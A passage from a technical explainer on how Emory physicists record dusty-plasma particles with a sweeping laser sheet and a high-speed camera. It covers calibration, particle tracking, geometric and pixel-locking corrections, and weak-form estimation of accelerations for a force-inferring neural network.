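| *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* | 1 or 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Yu and Burton, without magnet | 11 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Yu and Burton, with magnet | 15 | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |

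With 20 slices instead of 128, a camera running at the same speed as the one in the 2008 test recorded more than six times as many volumes per second. Coarse slices worked for Emory because its clouds were sparse, with few spheres close enough together for the software to confuse. But the slices could only be so thick, because the cloud was only 1 mm deep. *A single-camera, 3D scanning velocimetry system for quantifying active particle aggregations* (2021) describes a similar scanner, built for work outside plasma physics, whose 1 mm slices were thick enough for one to contain the whole Emory cloud.

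The larger advance was longer recordings. *Dynamical Inference of Forces Using Three-dimensional Tomographic Imaging of Dusty Plasmas*, the 2020 abstract, reported tracking up to 50 particles for tens of seconds. By 2023, Yu and Burton could track 1 to 30 particles through more than 10,000 volumes in a space of 1 to 10 cubic centimetres. They report that the software never lost a particle or mistook one for another in either of the clouds in the table.

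Burton's group has since used long recordings to study events that a short track would miss. Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, filmed clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 particles for 60 seconds each. The clusters rotated quietly as crystals most of the time, but burst into disordered motion, typically tens of seconds apart. A half-second track would rarely catch a burst, let alone show what led up to it. The group now takes 40 slices per volume and 100 to 500 volumes per second, which requires 4,000 to 20,000 frames per second. The scale is 20 to 50 micrometres per pixel horizontally and 50 to 100 vertically.

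### What the moving sheet demands

The main practical drawback of a moving sheet is that it depends on one very fast camera. A cloud twice as deep needs twice as many slices at the same spacing, so the camera must be twice as fast or record half as many volumes per second. Stereoscopy needs more cameras, and each one adds to the cost, but they can be much slower because every frame captures the whole depth at once.

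The camera also has to work in a magnetic field. In May 2022, Burton and Yu took their equipment to Auburn University to film dust in a much stronger field than they later used at Emory. The camera stopped working at 0.4 tesla, according to *Dynamical Inference and 3D Imaging of Magnetized Dusty Plasmas*, Burton's final report on the grant that paid for the trip. That is ten times the field in the later Emory recordings, so the problem did not arise there. The manufacturer has since helped the group find a workaround. The trip also helped them add a magnetic field to their own plasma.

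Crowding limits how long the software can reliably track each particle, however long the camera records. When two spheres come within about two pixels or slices of each other, the software may swap their identities. With 50 spheres in the same space instead of 15, there would be roughly 12 times as many pairs and close encounters. Yu and Burton recommend stereoscopy for much denser clouds. They also suggest that better software could extend their own method, for example by using a particle's usual brightness and height to recognize it after an encounter.

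### From a dozen particles to thousands

The group has nevertheless gone on to scan much larger clouds. In October 2024, Li and Burton reported in *Dynamics and structure of dense dusty plasmas using 3D tomographic imaging* that they had measured the positions and velocities of thousands of particles at once. They were studying how a flat crystal turns into a three-dimensional liquid, in which particles often line up vertically in twos and threes.

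They described that change with the pair correlation function, which gives the chance of finding another particle at each distance compared with a random arrangement. They also averaged over small regions to map how density and temperature vary within the sheath. Neither measurement requires following individual particles for more than a few volumes. Velocity can be measured from a short stretch of track, and the pair correlation function can be calculated from a single volume.

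In their 2025 paper *Non-reciprocal interactions in the pairing dynamics of a dusty plasma*, Li, Yu and colleagues compared such recordings with simulations to study how the vertical pairs form. They found that pair formation depends on the particles' kinetic energy and how densely they are packed.

In the newest work, *Characterizing a Nonreciprocal Active Fluid using 3D Laser Sheet Tomography* (2026), Li, Burton and colleagues follow individual particles over time but draw their conclusions from statistics on thousands of them. They measured how fast particles spread out, how often one makes an unusually large move, and how much the number of particles in a region fluctuates. Most materials made of particles jam as they become denser. In this cloud the particles moved more when they were close together, which the physicists attribute to the non-reciprocal forces between them. If the tracking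 occasionally swapped two similar particles, these statistics would barely change, but in a cloud of 15 the same error would corrupt two of the 15 tracks the network learns from.

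## Recording the particles with a moving sheet of laser light

A 2.5-watt diode laser emits a green beam with a wavelength of 532 nanometres. The beam strikes a small mirror 500 mm from the centre of the cloud. The mirror is mounted on a galvanometer, a motor that turns through a small angle in proportion to the voltage driving it. A cylindrical lens, which bends light in one direction only, fans the beam out horizontally into a sheet, and another lens focuses the sheet vertically to keep it thin.

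Yu and Burton measured how the brightness of the sheet varies with height where the spheres float. The brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13 mm, so the sheet has no sharp edges. The light is at least half as bright as at its centre across a thickness of 0.31 mm, about 30 times the diameter of a sphere.

A sphere in the sheet scatters some of the light up to a high-speed camera 525 mm above the cloud. The position of the bright spot in the image gives the sphere's horizontal coordinates, x and y. One pixel covers about 0.05 mm, so a cloud 10 mm across spans about 200 pixels. The sphere's height, z, is the height of the sheet when the sphere appears brightest.

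### The sweep

A function generator, which produces repeating voltages, drives the mirror with a sawtooth wave. The voltage changes steadily, jumps back to its starting value and begins again. The sheet therefore crosses the cloud at a constant speed, returns quickly and crosses again in the same direction, so a sphere at a fixed height lights up at equal intervals. If the sheet travelled up and down at the same speed, a sphere near the top would light up twice in quick succession and then stay dark for most of the cycle.

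To move the sheet by 4 mm at a distance of 500 mm, the mirror has to turn by only 0.23 degrees, because the reflected beam turns through twice that angle. The mirror's inertia keeps it from reversing instantly, so the real motion is a sawtooth with rounded corners, and the sheet's height changes in proportion to time only in the middle of the cycle. In Yu and Burton's tests, each cycle produced 20 images, and their software discarded the first two and the last two, so the whole cloud has to fit within the remaining 16.

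The sheet also has to move much faster than the spheres. In the most active training recording, the vertical motion had a standard deviation of 0.12 mm. A sphere bobbing regularly 25 times a second with that standard deviation would move 0.17 mm above and below its middle height and reach a top speed of 27 mm per second. A sheet that sweeps through 4 mm, 200 times a second, moves at about 800 mm per second, or 30 times as fast, so a sphere barely moves while the sheet crosses it. If the two speeds were similar, a sphere moving with the sheet would stay lit through many images, and its height would be hard to define.

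A fast sweep also shortens the delay between photographing the top and the bottom of the cloud. At 800 mm per second, the sheet takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross a cloud 1 mm deep. A sphere circling at 40 mm per second travels 0.05 mm, or one pixel, in that time. The software later adjusts all positions in a sweep to the same moment.

Finally, the camera and the mirror must stay synchronized. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* describes synchronizing the camera's clock with the function generator. Without this, even a tiny mismatch would add up. If the two clocks differed by 10 parts per million, the camera would be four images out of step with the mirror by the end of a 49.4-second recording at 8,000 images per second. With slices 0.1 mm apart, a stationary sphere would seem to have risen or sunk by 0.4 mm.

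### Calibrating the height

The voltage sent to the mirror does not directly give the height of the sheet in millimetres, so Yu and Burton measured it with two pieces of paper. They stood an isosceles right triangle of stiff paper at the centre of the imaging area and placed a paper rectangle 4 mm behind it.

When the sheet hits the triangle, it leaves a bright line across the paper. The triangle's width varies with height, so the length of the line depends on the height of the sheet. If the right angle is at the top, the line grows by 2 mm for every 1 mm the sheet moves down. If the triangle stands on one of its short sides, the line grows by 1 mm. A one-pixel error in the length would cause an error of 0.025 to 0.05 mm in the height.

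The camera measures the line in pixels, and the number of pixels per millimetre changes slightly with height because a higher line is closer to the lens. The part of the sheet that misses the triangle lights up a line on the rectangle. This line has the same true length at every height, so its apparent length changes only with its distance from the camera. Dividing the triangle line's length in pixels by this apparent length converts it into millimetres, and the known angles of the triangle convert that length into a height.

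Yu and Burton ran the camera at 19.95 times the sweep frequency so that it would photograph different heights in each cycle. At exactly 20 times, it would photograph the same 20 heights every cycle, giving too few points on the curve of height against time to show exactly where the straight part begins and ends. At 19.95 times, each image falls 1/399 of a cycle later in the sweep than the image taken 20 frames earlier. After 20 cycles, the camera has taken 399 images at different, evenly spaced points in the cycle. Because the mirror repeats the same motion in every cycle, these images can be put in order to show one cycle in as much detail as a camera 20 times faster would. At 200 sweeps per second, this takes a tenth of a second and needs a camera speed of only 3,990 images per second.

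The calibration showed that the height changed linearly with time over a wide region in the middle of the cycle. The slope was 3.2 mm per cycle for every 100 millivolts of driving voltage. The slope hardly depended on the frequency. At 300 millivolts, Yu gives 9.29 mm per cycle at 200 sweeps per second and 9.38 mm at 500, a difference of 1%. The physicists could therefore change the sweep rate without losing much depth. If the same calibration applies to the later training recordings, their 4 mm sweep needed about 125 millivolts.

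The paper triangle measures the laser sheet's height only at the centre. The sheet spreads out from the mirror, so its height differs slightly on the near and far sides of the cloud. The software corrects for this after tracking.

### The settings

To record the network's training data, Yu and colleagues doubled the camera speed and kept the faster of the two sweep rates that Yu and Burton had tested in 2023.

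| Recording | Sweeps per second | Images per second | Images per sweep | Longest possible exposure | Sweeps per vertical oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 11 spheres | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 ms | about 13 |
| Test with 15 spheres | 200 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.25 ms | about 8 |
| Training recordings | 200 | 8,000 | about 40 | 0.125 ms | about 8 |

A slow sweep was enough for the cloud of 11 spheres, which bobbed only about four times a second. The particles in the cloud stirred by the magnet oscillated up to six times as fast.

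### One recording in numbers

The 49.4-second training recording of 15 spheres, taken at 8,000 images per second, contains about 395,000 images. They form 9,880 volumes, which give 148,200 three-dimensional positions.

The sheet swept about 4 mm in 40 images, so successive slices were 0.1 mm apart. Because the sheet is thicker than that, each sphere shows up in several slices. If the centre of the sheet passes through a sphere in one image, the bell curve gives 74% of the peak brightness in the images just before and after, 31% in the next pair and 7% in the pair after that. In practice, a sphere is clearly visible in about five images. The software can use the rise and fall in brightness to locate each sphere more precisely than the spacing between slices.

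The group's earlier experiments with one or two spheres used slices 0.2 mm apart. At that spacing, the neighbouring images have only 31% of the peak brightness, and the next pair have 1%. A sphere then appears in two or three images, which give less information about the position of its centre.

Most of the 395,000 images contain no spheres. A cloud 1 mm deep takes up a quarter of the sweep. Because the laser sheet has some thickness, about 15 of the 40 images in each sweep show at least one sphere, and the rest show empty plasma above or below the cloud. Halving the depth of the sweep would put the slices 0.05 mm apart at the same camera speed, but it would leave less room for the unusable ends of the cycle and for clouds that float higher or lower than expected.

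A sphere bobbing 25 times a second with swings of 0.17 mm can move up or down by as much as 0.13 mm between one volume and the next, slightly more than one slice. In the calmest training recording, with 18 spheres at 1.20 Pa, the vertical motion had a standard deviation of 0.033 mm, and the same calculation gives a shift of less than 0.04 mm. Neither shift is large enough for one sphere to be mistaken for another, unless the two are already very close together.

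### Exposure and focus

For each image, the camera has to collect enough light from a tiny sphere in a fraction of a millisecond. Yu and Burton always used the longest exposure the frame rate allowed. At 8,000 images per second, the exposure can last at most 0.125 milliseconds, an eighth of the time available in the test with 11 spheres.

Motion blurs the spheres only slightly in these images. A sphere moving at 40 mm per second travels 0.005 mm, a tenth of a pixel, during a 0.125-millisecond exposure. At 1,000 images per second, it could move 0.04 mm during each exposure, almost a whole pixel. The faster camera setting therefore produces more images and sharper ones, but they are dimmer.

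The shortage of light also limited the choice of focus. Yu and Burton focused the camera sharply, which made each sphere a spot about two pixels wide. Such small spots cause pixel locking, a tracking error that biases measured positions towards certain places within a pixel. The usual remedy is to put the lens slightly out of focus, which spreads each spot over more pixels. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* explains that the group could not do this because the spots had to stay bright in such short exposures. They accepted the error and reduced it later in software.

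The lens cannot refocus during a sweep that lasts five thousandths of a second, so the spheres must look sharp at every height they reach. Yu and Burton report that the camera's depth of field, the range of distances over which the image stays sharp, was larger than the spheres' typical vertical movement. A wider lens aperture would let in more light but reduce the depth of field, and spheres near the top and bottom of the cloud would begin to blur.

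### More slices or more sweeps

At 8,000 images per second, the group could have made 400 sweeps of 20 slices per second instead of 200 sweeps of 40. The mirror could probably have moved that fast, since the calibration worked at 500 sweeps per second. A sphere bobbing 25 times a second would have appeared in 16 volumes per oscillation instead of eight.

Yu and colleagues chose finer slices, which give the network more accurate heights but limited the scan to 200 volumes per second. That rate was too low to infer the vertical forces, which Yu gives as the reason for leaving them out.

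Taking more slices also makes each one dimmer. The total light a sphere scatters during one crossing depends on how long the sheet takes to pass it, and the camera divides that light among the images. Doubling the number of slices at the same sweep rate roughly halves the light in each image. Doubling the sweep rate with the same number of slices has the same effect, because the sheet passes the sphere twice as quickly. In either case, a more powerful laser is the obvious way to get the extra detail without dimmer images.

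### Does the laser push the spheres?

A more powerful laser could disturb the experiment, because light carries momentum and pushes whatever it hits. Yu and Burton state that the net force from their laser was negligible once they had spread the beam into a sheet and swept it up and down. They give no figure, but it is possible to estimate one from

F = q × πa² × I / c

where a is the sphere's radius, I the intensity of the light, c the speed of light and q a coefficient that equals 1 if the sphere absorbs all the light that hits it. Liu, Goree and colleagues, in *Radiation pressure and gas drag forces on a melamine-formaldehyde microsphere*, measured q as 0.94 ± 0.11 for a sphere of the same plastic.

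Suppose the sheet is 20 mm wide, twice the width of the cloud, and sweeps 4 mm. Averaged over a sweep, 2.5 watts then cover 80 square millimetres, an intensity of about 31,000 watts per square metre. For a 9.46 µm sphere, the average force is

F = 0.94 × (7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ m²) × (31,000 W/m²) / (3.0 × 10⁸ m/s) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons.

This is about 0.1% of the sphere's weight. A stationary sheet centred on the sphere would push about 12 times as hard as the moving one.

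A narrow beam can move a particle easily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Experimental realization of a dusty plasma rocking ratchet with current reversal*, 2026) used two opposing beams to drive a single polystyrene sphere back and forth along a grooved electrode. They put the force at a laser power of only 17 milliwatts at 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ newtons, about 50 times the estimate for the Emory sheet. Their sphere was larger, 13 µm in radius, and their light was concentrated on it. *Investigating the growth cycles of titania and carbonaceous nano dusty plasmas* (2025) ranks the push from an imaging sheet as one of the two weakest forces on the dust, although its particles were much smaller and its laser power was about 300 milliwatts.

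The push is better compared with the other sideways forces than with the sphere's weight, because the sheet pushes sideways and those forces are also weak. The estimated force would accelerate a 9.46 µm sphere at about 0.01 metres per second squared. That is about a fifth of the deceleration from gas drag at 40 mm per second, and 2% of the acceleration of a sphere circling twice a second at a radius of 3 mm. So the push is small but perhaps not quite negligible for a measurement of horizontal forces.

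The laser light's push should still have little effect on the forces inferred between spheres. The light always pushes away from the mirror, and its push on one sphere does not depend on where the others are, except when one briefly shades another. The network's separate term for forces from the surroundings can account for a steady push like this.

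## Turning the images into particle paths

The camera records flat images, but the neural network needs the x, y and z coordinates of every sphere at every time step. Yu and Burton wrote code for this conversion and published it with their 2023 paper. The core of the code is Trackpy, a free program that finds small bright spots in images and follows them over time. The code works through a recording in seven steps:

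1. Find the image at which a sweep begins and, from there on, group the images into volumes.
2. Discard the ends of the sweep, where the height of the laser sheet does not change steadily.
3. Locate the centre of every bright spot, horizontally from its pixels and vertically from its slices.
4. Link each spot to a spot in the next volume. The linked positions of one sphere form its trajectory.
5. Correct the positions for pixel locking.
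6. Correct the heights for the spreading of the laser sheet, then the horizontal positions for the camera's angle of view.
7. Interpolate, so that all positions in a volume refer to the same moment.

The first step matters because the camera can start at any point in a sweep. If the code cut the series in the wrong place, a volume would combine the upper part of the cloud from one sweep with the lower part from the next. A sphere near the cut could then appear twice or not at all.

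### Locating the spheres

The code treats a volume as a block of small boxes called voxels, each one pixel wide and one slice deep. Programs of this kind first look for voxels that are brighter than all their neighbours. They then calculate the average position of the light around each one, giving brighter voxels more weight. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* compares this to finding a centre of mass, with brightness in place of mass.

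Suppose a sphere floats 0.03 mm above the centre of one slice, and the slices are 0.1 mm apart. With the laser sheet used at Emory, the sphere has 97% of its peak brightness in that slice, 87% and 43% in the two slices above, and 61% and 21% in the two below. If the slices are numbered from −2 to 2, the weighted average is

(−2 × 21 − 1 × 61 + 0 × 97 + 1 × 87 + 2 × 43) / (21 + 61 + 97 + 87 + 43) = 0.23 slices,

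or a little over 0.02 mm. That is much finer than the spacing of the slices, but it is still too low. The calculation leaves out the faint light in the next slices, which is stronger above the sphere's slice (12%) than below it (4%). Including those two slices brings the result to 0.028 mm. A calculation that cuts off the faint edges of a spot therefore pulls the result towards the centre of the brightest slice.

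### Linking the positions

Trackpy finds the spots in each volume separately, then matches them between volumes to follow each sphere. The usual method chooses the set of pairings between old and new spots with the smallest total squared distance, excluding any pairing that would require a sphere to move further than a set limit. The calculation does not use the spheres' size, brightness or direction of travel.

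This method works well unless two spheres come very close together. At the usual spacing and speed in Emory's stirred clouds, the total squared distance for the wrong pairing is about a hundred times larger than for the right one.

### Pixel locking

The same bias towards the centre occurs horizontally, where it causes pixel locking. In the extreme case, a spot smaller than a pixel lies entirely within one pixel, and the software can only place it at that pixel's centre, wherever it actually is within the pixel. Emory's spots were about two pixels wide, which gives some information about positions between pixel centres but doesn't remove the bias.

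The bias is easy to detect. A sphere that crosses many pixels should be found equally often at every position within a pixel, so the decimal parts of its measured coordinates should be spread evenly. In *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, they instead cluster strongly around whole numbers. To imitate the effect in simulations, the physicists replaced each true distance d from the pixel's centre, measured in pixels, with

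d* = ½ × (2d)^p

in the same direction, and added a small random error. They chose the exponent p at random between 1 and 4 for each simulated recording. With p = 1, the formula leaves the distance unchanged. With p = 2, a sphere a quarter of a pixel from the centre appears only an eighth of a pixel from it, an error of about 6 micrometres.

The correction, called SPIFF (single-pixel interior filling function), ranks all the measured positions within a pixel from left to right, then spreads them out evenly in the same order. In the example with p = 2, a sphere a quarter of a pixel to the right of the centre appears only an eighth of a pixel to the right. The spheres truly to its left make up 75% of the total, and they all still appear to its left. SPIFF therefore moves the measured position of one eighth to the point 75% of the way across the pixel, which is the sphere's true position.

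SPIFF works without information about the spot's shape, but it assumes that the true positions are spread evenly across the pixel. The stirred spheres in the training recordings travel across dozens of pixels, so they should satisfy this assumption much better than the nearly still spheres in the 2022 study, whose random motion covered only about one pixel. SPIFF also cannot remove random errors. It enlarges them near the centre of a pixel, where the measured positions are most crowded and it stretches them furthest apart. In the 2022 simulations, pixel locking still distorted the distribution of the spheres' velocities after the correction.

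After correction, the physicists estimated an error of about 4 micrometres horizontally (8% of a pixel) and 16 micrometres vertically (8% of the 0.2 mm between slices). To check this, they made digital films of bright dots moving across a projection screen, filmed the screen with the same camera so that the dots looked about as large as the spheres, and compared the tracked positions with the known ones. This tests the horizontal tracking well, but it doesn't reproduce how a sphere scatters light as a laser sheet passes.

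Yu and colleagues report a resolution of 50 micrometres horizontally and 100 vertically for the training recordings. These figures match the pixel size and slice spacing, so they probably describe the voxel grid rather than the error in a sphere's calculated centre. When the same physicists simulated the experiment, they added a random error of only 5 micrometres to each position.

Arn, a student in Burton's laboratory, also looked for an alternative to Trackpy's method of locating spots. *Precision particle tracking of discretized light spots in images using machine learning* (Arn, 2023) attributes the bias to both the division of the image into pixels and the method of finding the centre. Arn trained simple machine-learning models on simulated images of single particles at known positions. On other simulated images, the models did about as well as Trackpy or better in accuracy and the amount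 of pixel locking. Real images would be a harder test because they contain noise and reflections that a simulation may lack.

### Two corrections for geometry

The next two corrections account for light that travels at an angle, one for the laser sheet and one for the camera. Both follow from similar triangles.

Seen from the side, the laser sheet is a straight line from the mirror through the cloud, whose centre is y₀ = 500 mm from the mirror. The calibration gives the sheet's height relative to the mirror, z′, only at the cloud's centre. Because the line's slope is constant, a sphere on the sheet at a distance y beyond the centre has a height z, also relative to the mirror, that satisfies z/(y₀ + y) = z′/y₀.

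The camera is z₀ = 525 mm above the centre of the cloud. A sphere at height z above the middle level is closer to the lens, so parallax makes it appear further from the centre of the image than it really is. The line from the lens through the sphere meets the middle level at the apparent position y′. This line and the camera's vertical axis form two similar triangles. The larger has height z₀ and base y′, and the smaller has height z₀ − z and base y, the sphere's true position, so y/(z₀ − z) = y′/z₀. The same applies to x.

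The three corrections are therefore

z = z′ × (y₀ + y′) / y₀

y = y′ × (z₀ − z) / z₀

x = x′ × (z₀ − z) / z₀

The first formula uses the apparent distance y′ because the code has not yet calculated the true distance y. For a sphere measured at y′ = 10 mm and z′ = 1 mm, the formulas give

z = 1 × 510/500 = 1.020 mm

y = 10 × (525 − 1.02)/525 = 9.981 mm

The uncorrected height was 20 micrometres too low, and the uncorrected horizontal position was 19 micrometres too far out. Using y′ instead of y in the first formula changes the height by only 0.04 micrometres, so repeating the calculation is unnecessary.

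Errors of 20 micrometres are less than half a pixel, but they are five times the estimated horizontal tracking error. The spheres stayed closer to the centre in the training recordings. At 5 mm from the centre and 0.5 mm above the middle level, both errors are about 5 micrometres, similar to the tracking error.

### False peaks at 3.3 and 4.5 cycles per second

Parallax is a systematic error that makes the measured horizontal position depend on height. It is more harmful than its size suggests because the experiment was designed to find out how horizontal forces depend on height.

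Yu and Burton found the effect in a recording of spheres that swung sideways about 0.6 times a second and bobbed up and down about 3.9 times a second. They calculated the Fourier spectrum, which gives the strength of the motion at each frequency, for a sphere's uncorrected horizontal position. Besides the peak from the real motion at 0.6 cycles per second, the spectrum had two smaller peaks near 3.3 and 4.5 cycles per second. The rapid part of the horizontal motion also followed the sphere's height.

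The two peaks come from multiplying one oscillation by another. To a good approximation, the measured position is

y′ = y + yz/z₀

If the sphere swings sideways as A cos(ω₁t) and bobs as B cos(ω₂t), the extra term is

(AB/z₀) cos(ω₁t) cos(ω₂t) = (AB/2z₀) [cos((ω₂ − ω₁)t) + cos((ω₂ + ω₁)t)]

The error therefore appears at the difference and the sum of the two real frequencies, 3.9 − 0.6 = 3.3 and 3.9 + 0.6 = 4.5. With a sideways swing of 10 mm and a vertical swing of 1 mm, each false oscillation has an amplitude of about 0.01 mm, a thousandth of the real sideways motion. But rapid oscillations involve large accelerations for their size, so the error would matter more when the physicists calculated forces.

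The geometric correction removed both peaks and the connection with height. This is good evidence that parallax caused them, because the correction uses only the measured distances to the mirror and the camera, and Yu and Burton did not adjust anything to remove the peaks.

### One moment for the whole cloud

The sheet takes about a millisecond to cross the cloud, and the spheres keep moving as it does. Without a correction, the measured distance between two spheres at different heights would be slightly wrong, and the error would depend on the direction they were moving.

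A bobbing sphere also lights up at uneven intervals, because the sheet reaches it a little later when it has risen and a little earlier when it has sunk. Yu and Burton therefore interpolate between the recorded positions to estimate where every sphere was at the middle of each sweep.

The simplest way to estimate a sphere's position at the middle of a sweep is to draw a straight line between two recorded positions. If the camera recorded the sphere 0.6 milliseconds after the middle, its previous recording was about 4.4 milliseconds before the middle. The estimate is then 88% of the later position plus 12% of the earlier one. For a sphere circling twice a second at a radius of 3 mm, ignoring the curve of the path would cause an error of less than a micrometre. For the fastest bobbing, the error in height could reach about 6 micrometres. Interpolating along a curve would reduce it.

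### When two spheres come close

The most damaging error is an identity swap between two spheres that come within two voxels of each other. In the training recordings, two voxels span about 0.1 mm horizontally and 0.2 mm vertically.

There are two ways for this to go wrong. Spots two pixels wide begin to merge when they are two pixels apart, so the software may find one sphere where there are two. When the spots separate again, it has to guess which is which. But even if it finds both spheres, it may link them wrongly. Suppose sphere A is at 0 and sphere B at 0.10 mm along the same line. A passes just above B, reaching 0.15 mm by the next volume, while B stays where it is. The correct pairing has a total squared distance of

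0.15² + 0² = 0.0225

The wrong pairing, in which A moves to 0.10 mm and B to 0.15 mm, has only

0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125

so the software chooses the wrong one.

Trackpy locates the spheres in each volume separately before linking them, which makes both problems worse. The previous volumes show that two spheres are approaching and how fast each is moving, but the program does not use this information to find spots. Yu and Burton suggest a more advanced algorithm such as Shake-the-Box. In the example, predicting A's position from its speed would give 0.15 mm and make the right pairing obvious. The researchers also suggest using average kinetic energy, besides brightness and height, to recognize a sphere after an encounter.

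Such encounters are uncommon because the spheres repel one another. Without screening, two 9.46 µm spheres that each carry 10,000 surplus electrons and approach head-on at 20 mm per second would stop 0.35 mm apart. At 40 mm per second, they would get within about 0.09 mm. Most approach more slowly than that because all the spheres circle in the same direction. But a recording has thousands of volumes and many pairs of spheres, so a few close encounters are still possible.

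A single swap can distort the average heights of both particles. In the training recording of 15 spheres, one small sphere had an average height of 0.234 mm on the scale used for the analysis, and one large sphere had an average of −0.161 mm. If the software had swapped them halfway through, both trajectories would have averaged about 0.04 mm, and the network would have treated them as two medium-sized spheres. Swapping two small spheres with averages of 0.234 and 0.232 mm would hardly have changed either average.

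Yu and colleagues report taking special care to distinguish spheres that were very close together in the training recordings, but they do not describe how. They refer readers to the 2022 and 2023 papers for the tracking method, and the 2023 paper offers only the suggestions above for close pairs. However, the settings show that using 40 slices instead of 20 in the same 4 mm sweep halved the vertical distance at which the software could confuse two spheres. With 20 slices, two slices would have covered 0.4 mm, almost half the depth of the cloud.

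### Results of the two test recordings

Yu and Burton tested the whole procedure on two different clouds. The 11 spheres at 0.1 Pa moved about 10 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically, and the 15 spheres stirred by the magnet moved about 3 mm sideways and 0.2 mm vertically. They report that they lost no spheres and mistook none for another in over 200 seconds of the first cloud and over 50 seconds of the second.

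A lost sphere is easy to detect because every volume should contain 11 or 15 positions. Swapping two spheres leaves the count unchanged, so swaps are harder to rule out, but the trajectories of the 15 spheres give some indirect evidence against them. Yu and Burton divided the recording into windows of 1.65 seconds, about three turns of the cloud, and measured how much each sphere moved in each. One sphere that floated high in the cloud moved further sideways than average in every window, and one that floated low always moved less. If the software had swapped these two, their curves would have changed places.

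Vertical motion was less regular. The low sphere usually bobbed less than average, but its bobbing grew stronger in the last five seconds. Bobbing frequency was a much better guide to a sphere's identity, because it rose closely with average height across all 15 spheres. Frequent swaps would have weakened this relationship. A swap between two spheres of nearly the same size could still have gone unnoticed, but it would have done the least harm.

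### Faults and remedies

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes start at the wrong image | Spheres appear twice in a volume or are missing | Detect the start of each sweep |
| Uneven sheet motion at the ends of the sweep | Wrong heights near the top and bottom of the sweep | Discard the end images and keep the cloud in the middle |
| Pixel locking | Decimal parts of positions cluster around whole pixels | SPIFF correction |
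| Sloping laser sheet | Height errors that grow with distance from the centre | Multiply z′ by (y₀ + y′)/y₀ |
| Camera parallax | Horizontal position follows height, with false peaks at 3.3 and 4.5 cycles per second in one recording | Multiply x′ and y′ by (z₀ − z)/z₀ |
| Different recording times within a sweep | Uneven time steps and slightly wrong distances between moving spheres | Interpolate to the middle of the sweep |
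| Merged spots | Too few spheres in a volume | Thinner slices, or an algorithm that predicts positions |
| Identity swap | Lasting change in a trajectory's average height or bobbing frequency | More volumes per second, predicted positions, or identification by brightness and height |

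## How position errors affect the measured accelerations

The tracking code gives positions, but forces show up only in accelerations. Yu and colleagues fitted their network to the equation

acceleration = forces from the other spheres + force from the surroundings − γ × velocity

where each force is a reduced force, meaning force divided by the sphere's mass. The acceleration has to come from the recorded positions, and small errors in position can become very large errors in acceleration.

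### Differentiating twice

The simplest way to calculate an acceleration uses three successive positions:

a = (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / Δ²

Δ is the time between volumes, 0.005 seconds. If the software places a stationary sphere 5 micrometres too far to the right in the middle volume, the formula gives an acceleration of −2 × 0.005 mm / (0.005 s)² = −400 mm/s².

If all three positions have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the error in the acceleration has a standard deviation of

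√(1² + 2² + 1²) × σ/Δ² = √6 × σ/Δ²

For σ = 5 µm, the acceleration error is 490 mm/s². Yu and colleagues added a 5 µm error to each position when they simulated the experiment. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* estimates a similar error, 4 µm, for horizontal tracking.

The real accelerations are no larger than that. A sphere circling f times a second at radius r accelerates at (2πf)²r, which is about 470 mm/s² at two turns per second and a radius of 3 mm. Most of the training clouds were more compact. The standard deviation of the horizontal motion ranged from 0.96 mm in the recording of nine spheres to 2.24 mm in the recording of 15. At two cycles per second, typical accelerations along x or y would be about 150 mm/s² in the first and 350 mm/s² in the second. Two cycles per second is an assumption. Yu gives a range of 0.5 to 3 for horizontal motion in the two test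 clouds, and at 3 the accelerations would be a little more than twice as large.

The problem was far worse in the laboratory's earlier study of nearly still spheres. The spheres moved by about 0.05 mm, and the horizontal confinement accelerated them by only 0.05 to 0.2 mm/s². At 50 volumes per second and with position errors of 4 µm, the three-point formula gives a noise of 24 mm/s². Instead of using measured accelerations, the physicists simulated 400,000 paths of a single sphere, summarized each with more than 100 statistical features, and trained models to infer the forces from those features. In the later experiment, stirring the cloud made the real accelerations more than a thousand times larger, which is a large part of why its method could use accelerations.

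A faster camera would make accelerations from the three-point formula noisier. At 400 volumes per second, Δ would be half as long and the noise four times as large.

### The weak form

Yu and colleagues avoided differentiating the positions by using the weak form, a method they credit to a 2019 paper by Gurevich, Reinbold and Grigoriev. It compares forces and accelerations averaged over a short time window instead of at single moments. The average uses a weight function,

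w(t) = (30/T⁵) × (t² − T²/4)²

where t runs from −T/2 to T/2. The window length T is 16 time steps, or 80 milliseconds. The weights add up to 1, are largest in the middle and fall smoothly to zero at both ends. The middle 40 milliseconds contribute 79% of the average.

Integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives from the position x to the weight function. Dots stand for differentiation with respect to time:

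∫ w ẍ dt = [w ẋ] − ∫ ẇ ẋ dt

= [w ẋ] − [ẇ x] + ∫ ẅ x dt

The terms in square brackets are the differences between the two ends of the window. They vanish because both w and its slope ẇ are zero there, which leaves

∫ w ẍ dt = ∫ ẅ x dt

The left side is the average acceleration. The right side contains only measured positions and the second derivative of a known formula,

ẅ(t) = (120/T⁵) × (3t² − T²/4)

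The velocity in the drag term needs just one integration by parts, and its average is −∫ ẇ x dt.

Because the camera records separate volumes, the computer replaces the integral with a sum over 17 positions, the central one and the eight on either side of it. The computer weights the positions by Simpson's rule, a standard way of estimating an integral from evenly spaced values. The sum is exactly zero for a sphere at rest or moving at constant velocity, and is accurate to within 0.04% for a sphere with constant acceleration.

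Anyone rewriting the code should watch the limits of this sum. Yu and colleagues print them as −τ and τ, where τ = 16 is the number of steps in the window, although they define the weight function only from −τ/2 to τ/2. Yu's thesis has the narrower limits. They are also the ones that fit the published description of the data, in which each window contains forces at 15 time steps. (The weights at the two ends are zero, so the forces there do not matter, but ẅ is not zero at the ends and the acceleration needs all 17 positions.)

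### How much noise remains

Yu and colleagues do not state how much the weak form reduces the noise, but it follows from their weight function if the errors in different volumes are independent and equally large. Each position contributes to the sum with a known coefficient. Adding up the squares of the 17 coefficients and taking the square root gives a noise of

0.026 × σ/Δ²

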